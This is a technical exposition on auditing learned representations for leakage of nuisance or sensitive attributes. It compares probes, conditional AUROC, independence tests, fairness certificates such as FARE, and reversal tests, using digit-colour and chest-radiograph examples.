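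Because the probe is linear, these shares are lower bounds, and comparisons between them can mislead. On one dataset, the share for location fell from 16% to 3% when a vision transformer replaced the convolutional encoder. The transformer may have discarded the location or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

The same study shows why leakage should be measured after training. The researchers penalized the difference between the two representations. Increasing the penalty's weight removed more of the missing properties when the temperature, which controls how sharply the loss separates matching from mismatched pairs, was fixed. When the temperature was learned, it fell during training, and at the largest penalty weights the representation contained about as much nuisance information as it did without the penalty.

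The share of uncertainty removed also depends on whether the probe is given the label. In the digit task, Ŷ alone removes 12% of the uncertainty about colour when it is based only on shape, and 20% at q = 0.2. When the probe already has the label, adding Ŷ removes 0% and 2.8%, respectively.

Description length adds the cost of learning the probe. Imagine sending the colours of many images to somebody who already has their labels and representations:

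1. Send a first block of colours without any help from R.
2. Train a probe on the colours sent so far. The receiver trains an identical one.
3. Use the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, so that likely colours take fewer bits.
4. Repeat until the receiver has every colour, and add up the bits.

For 1,000 digit images, a receiver who knew all the probabilities in advance would need 469 bits with the label alone and 456 bits with both the label and Ŷ. But the receiver must learn four proportions instead of two, and by a standard approximation each adds ½ log₂ 1,000, or about 5 bits. Using Ŷ therefore saves only about 3 bits, and below roughly 700 images it makes the message longer.

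Measuring message length suits studies of how easy a shortcut is to extract, such as Mendelson and Belinkov's. But a long message can mean either that the nuisance is absent or that it is hard to learn from the available examples.

### AUROC within labels

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues define a conditional AUROC that compares only cases with the same label. For a score s that tries to predict a binary nuisance,

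AUROC_cond = Σ v_y · AUROC(s; Z | Y = y),

v_y = n_y1 · n_y0 / (n_01 · n_00 + n_11 · n_10),

where the sum runs over the two labels and n_yz is the number of test cases with label y and nuisance value z. Each label's weight is its share of the same-label pairs that differ in the nuisance.

If R ⟂ Z | Y, every score computed from R has a conditional AUROC of 0.5. For the mixed digit predictors, the conditional AUROC is 0.5 + q/2, because a binary prediction's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by half the accuracy gap between the two colours. This excess is therefore proportional to the accuracy lost when the colour correlation is reversed, whereas mutual information rises with the square of that loss.

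An AUROC over the whole population mixes conditional leakage with the association between label and nuisance. If we randomly pair green digits with red ones, only 18% of pairs share a label. In 81%, the green digit has label 1 and the red one has label 0, so a score that only predicts the label ranks most of these pairs correctly. This is why the predictor that uses only shape has an AUROC of 0.70 for colour without any conditional leakage.

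### Two audits that a leaking representation can pass

He, Li and colleagues criticize the common practice of declaring a representation safe when a linear probe for the nuisance has an AUROC close to 0.5. After LEACE, a representation passes this check by construction on the data used to fit the eraser, but passing does not rule out leakage on new data, leakage to nonlinear probes, or dependence on the nuisance within labels.

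The other audit compares an attack on R with guessing Z from the label. The label alone can reach an AUROC of

0.5 + |β|/2,

where β is again the difference between the two nuisance groups in how common label 1 is. This is a ceiling for any score computed from R when R ⟂ Z | Y holds, so an attack that exceeds it proves leakage. The mistake is to treat an attack below it as proof of safety. In the digit task β is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.90, while the predictor with q = 0.2 reaches only 0.76. It gains on pairs with the same label but loses on pairs with different labels, because it often gets the label wrong. A predictor could follow colour on up to two-thirds of the images and still pass.

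The chest radiographs are a real example. After LEACE, the representation passed the linear-probe audit on the fitting data. It would also have passed the attack audit, because the attack on new patients reached 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. However, the conditional AUROC for the chest tube was still 0.771.

Population scores can also rank methods wrongly. The attack's overall AUROC was 0.857 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE, although the two left about the same leakage within diagnoses. Task-conditional LEACE looked worse because it is designed to keep the information that the diagnosis gives about the tube.

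### Rules for a sound probe

A probe should be trained on data that was not used to train the encoder or fit an eraser, and its final score should come from separate data. If the same patient appears in both training and test data, a probe can succeed by recognizing the patient. He, Li and colleagues kept all images of a patient together. They fitted the eraser on 80% of the training patients and trained the probes on the other 20%, holding back a tenth of each group for model selection. They scored everything on a separate set of patients.

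One class of probe isn't enough to measure leakage, as the gap between linear and neural probes on the erased face photographs showed. A linear probe with the label as an extra input can also miss leakage, because it must use the same direction in R for both labels. In the earlier example with R = Y xor Z, R indicates opposite nuisance values under the two labels, so this probe finds nothing. Fitting a separate probe for each label solves this.

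Tuning should optimize the quantity that the study reports. In the radiograph experiments, the validation data contained only one to nine tubes without a collapsed lung, so the researchers chose between attackers by overall AUROC instead of the conditional AUROC they reported. For two of the three encoders, this sometimes picked the weaker attacker. The reported conditional AUROCs were 0.671 and 0.648, but the neural attackers alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

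The baseline is the same kind of probe, given only Y. A common alternative is to shuffle the nuisance values over the whole dataset, but this also destroys the association between label and nuisance. In the digit task, a probe on clean shape would identify colour 70% of the time, compared with 50% after shuffling, and the difference would look like a leak. The shuffled baseline in the mouse-age study had the same weakness. Shuffling only among cases with the same label preserves the permitted association and shows how high a probe can score by chance.

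A score also needs a confidence interval, preferably from resampling whole patients rather than images. For the radiographs, the 95% interval around 0.771 ran from 0.744 to 0.797, well above the researchers' noise limit of 0.578. However, just over half the weight in that score comes from patients without a collapsed lung, and only 170 of their images show a tube. The interval reflects uncertainty in the test data but not variation from retraining the attackers.

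Even a careful probe that fails rules out only probes like itself. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (2019) asks when the failure of a limited adversary implies that any adversary would fail. One example concerns the output of a linear classifier whose direction overlaps with the sensitive attribute's direction by an amount μ. For an adversary with n examples and a network of size k, the squared loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

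2(1 + 3μ)² · √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + 36μ²/k + 24μ/√k,

with probability 1 − δ. A loss of 1 means that the adversary has learned nothing. With μ = 0.1, n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.16, so a stronger adversary might reach a loss of 0.84 even if this one failed completely. The bound also contains μ, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

### Kernel scores and independence tests

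Kernel scores don't require training a probe, but they depend on the bandwidth and so have no natural scale. At q = 0.2, raising the bandwidth from 1 to 10 lowers the maximum mean discrepancy within a label from 0.031 to 0.0004. A score is therefore useful mainly for comparing representations that are scaled the same way and measured with the same kernel.

A conditional-independence test uses a score to decide whether conditional independence is violated, at a chosen false-alarm rate. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues note that with few label values and enough data, the problem reduces to testing ordinary independence within each label. For the digit predictions at a 5% false-alarm rate, such a test needs about 500 images to detect q = 0.2 80% of the time, and about 50,000 to detect q = 0.02 equally often, although the smaller violation still lowers performance by 1.3 points under reversal.

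A test may fail to find dependence only because the sample is small. With enough data, it will also detect leakage too weak to matter. With a million images, for example, it would almost always detect q = 0.01, which lowers reversed accuracy by less than a point. A p-value therefore needs to be accompanied by an estimate of the size of the dependence.

When the label is continuous, the result can also depend on the choice of test. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues tested whether car insurance prices in four US states depended on whether a neighbourhood was mostly non-white, after accounting for drivers' risk. Two versions of a regression-based test found no significant dependence in California. All the other tests, including a corrected version of one of those two, found dependence in every state. A positive result may also be a false alarm caused by errors in the regression on the label, a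 problem that He, Pogodin and colleagues studied.

### Certificates for every downstream model

A certificate is an upper limit on the disparity Δ, the gap between two groups in how often a classifier predicts 1. It covers every classifier that anyone could train on R, and it holds with a stated probability.

No finite sample can support a useful limit of this kind for an arbitrary encoder. Suppose that R is a unique serial number for each person, and that a full list links each number to the person's group. A sample contains the groups of only the people in it. No auditor working from the sample could predict the groups of new people, yet the true disparity could be 100 points.

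Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, make this precise with a relative of mutual information,

I_χ² = E[(p(r | x)/p(r) − 1)²],

where the average treats x and r as independent draws. For a deterministic encoder and n examples, they prove that any auditor's average error in the worst case is at least (1 − 1/I_χ²)ⁿ. If the encoder sorts inputs into k cells, I_χ² is k − 1. An auditor with 1,000 examples and 1,001 cells could therefore be wrong by 37 points on average, whereas with 20 cells the lower limit is practically zero. An encoder that gives every input its own representation can make I_χ² infinite.

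Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, restrict the encoder to a decision tree, so that every input in the same leaf has the same representation. The certificate then takes four steps:

1. Use the training data to bound how common each group is.
2. On separate data, count the members of each group in every leaf, and compute an upper confidence limit on how well the leaf identifies the group.
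3. Average these limits over a third set of data and add a margin for sampling error. The result, S, bounds the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary, meaning its average accuracy over the two groups.
4. Report 2S − 1 as the limit on Δ.

The last step works because any classifier can serve as a guess about group membership, so its disparity can't exceed what the best adversary achieves. The procedure requires the examples to be independent draws from the population of interest, but it applies to any distribution and any kind of classifier.

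On health records, one representation gave a classifier with 79.3% accuracy and a disparity of 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some ordinary classifiers had larger disparities than the original classifier, but all 24 stayed below the certificate. In other prediction tasks on the same records, classifiers with disparities of at most 5 points had certificates between 12 and 57 points. The certificate also has to cover a classifier designed to separate the groups, which accounts for part of that gap. Restricting the representation discards information, but the best accuracy was at most 1.5 points below that of a model trained on the original data.

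Gitiaux and Rangwala restrict R by adding Gaussian noise instead. If B is the greatest length of the vector before noise and σ the noise's standard deviation, the average error of a suitable auditor is at most

2 · exp(B²/(2σ²)) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples in the two groups. With 50,000 in each, this is 3 points when σ = B and 13 points when σ = B/2. When σ = B/3 it exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. The noise must therefore be about as large as the signal, and the limit applies to the average over samples rather than to the particular sample an auditor has.

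Two later methods let the user choose the limit. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, train an encoder on one part of the data and use another part to test an upper bound on I(R; Z). The method releases the encoder if the bound is low enough for the inequality of Gupta and colleagues to guarantee that disparity stays within the chosen limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't try a second encoder on the same test data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

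Information bounds of this kind tend to be loose. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore train an adversary to predict the group, measure its disparity on held-out data and compute a confidence limit. At 90% confidence, the released encoders stayed within the chosen disparity limit in at least 90% of runs. Several competing methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE also kept disparities low, but its certified bounds were often several times larger than the desired limits.

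The tighter limit requires the stronger assumption that the adversary is close to the best possible. The confidence interval covers sampling error in the adversary's score but not the chance that a better adversary exists, and earlier experiments with critics showed how large the difference between adversaries can be. The method also assumes that the estimates are approximately normal and that new data come from the same distribution.

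Most certificates concern marginal independence, so they can fail when the association between label and nuisance changes. For example, a digit predictor that uses only shape has a disparity of 40 points between the colours in the training data. If colour agreed with the label in 99% of images instead of 90%, the disparity would be 49 points, and a tight certificate from the training data would no longer hold.

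Applying the same procedure within each label avoids this, because p(r | y, z) is the same throughout the family of distributions. A limit on the accuracy gap between colours within labels then also limits the accuracy drop under reversal. In the digit task, the drop is at most 0.8 times the gap. But because one colour is rare within each label, a tight limit requires many images. With 500 images per label and an estimated gap of zero, an approximate 95% limit is still 13 points. Lowering it to 2 points takes about 20,000 images per label, even though Ŷ has only two possible values.

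### Reversal tests

A reversal test measures reliance directly. About 100 reversed digit images are enough to distinguish 62% accuracy from 75% four times in five. The difficulty is usually to obtain such images, but if every combination of label and nuisance occurs in ordinary held-out data, the groups can stand in for them. At q = 0.2, accuracy is 80% when colour agrees with the label and 60% when it doesn't, so for any share a of agreeing images it is

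0.6 + 0.2a.

This calculation assumes that each group's images look the same after the shift. Its precision depends on the size of the rare group. With 1,000 held-out images, about 100 have the unusual colour, so the estimate of reversed accuracy has a standard error of 4.4 points.

Group accuracies also help detect reliance on colour in a predictor that scores well under reversal. The earlier predictor that used colour to achieve marginal independence scored 79% under reversal, compared with 75% for shape alone. Its accuracy was 54% on images whose colour agreed with the label and 82% on the others, so it relied on colour more heavily than the predictor with q = 0.2.

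The test can reveal failures only under the shifts that evaluators try. The earlier predictor Ŷ = Y xor Z would keep its 90% accuracy under any association between label and nuisance, and its accuracy would change only if the frequencies of the nuisance values changed. A conditional AUROC would have revealed the problem before any such shift, because Ŷ and Y together determine Z.

A reversal test also covers only one predictor. A representation may pass because its final layer ignores the nuisance, then fail after someone retrains that layer on data where the nuisance and the label are strongly associated. Leakage measures are therefore a better guide than a reversal test for a representation that others will reuse. The reversal test is better suited to a finished classifier with a known set of likely shifts.

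Measuring both leakage within labels and reversed accuracy helps to locate a fault. If leakage is high but reversed accuracy is stable, the predictor probably does not use the nuisance information in R. If a strong probe finds almost no leakage in a large sample and accuracy still falls, the new data probably differ in something other than the recorded nuisance, such as a scanner's traces outside the part of the image used as Z.

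Unless the table gives another target, its sample sizes are for detecting q = 0.2 in the digit task in four out of five attempts.

| Measure | Condition tested | Blind spot | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | R ⟂ Z, or R ⟂ Z \| Y if the probe has Y | Evidence too weak to change the likeliest answer | No sample is large enough here, unless both colours count equally |
| Probe log loss | As above | Information the probe can't extract; overconfidence can hide a leak | About 1,900 test images |
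| Share of entropy removed | Usually R ⟂ Z | As for log loss; without Y, it counts permitted information as leakage | As for log loss |
| Description length | R ⟂ Z, or R ⟂ Z \| Y if the probe has Y | Confuses absent information with information that is hard to learn | More than about 700 images before Ŷ shortens the message |
| AUROC over the population | R ⟂ Z | Leakage within labels | Cases with a recorded nuisance |
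| AUROC within labels | R ⟂ Z \| Y | Weak attackers; an average can hide one leaking label | About 500 images, 50 of them with the unusual colour |
| Kernel score | R ⟂ Z or R ⟂ Z \| Y | Dependence at a scale the bandwidth misses | Enough pairs within each label, or a good regression on a continuous one |
| Conditional-independence test | R ⟂ Z \| Y | Small leaks in small samples; it doesn't measure harm | About 500 images; more for a continuous label |
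| Certificate | Usually a limit on violations of R ⟂ Z; within labels if Y is available | Shifts outside its assumptions; some methods also assume a near-optimal adversary | About 20,000 images per label for a 2-point limit on the gap of a clean predictor |
| Reversal test | Stable accuracy of one predictor under one shift | Other shifts, other predictors and unrecorded nuisances | About 100 reversed images, or enough of every rare combination |
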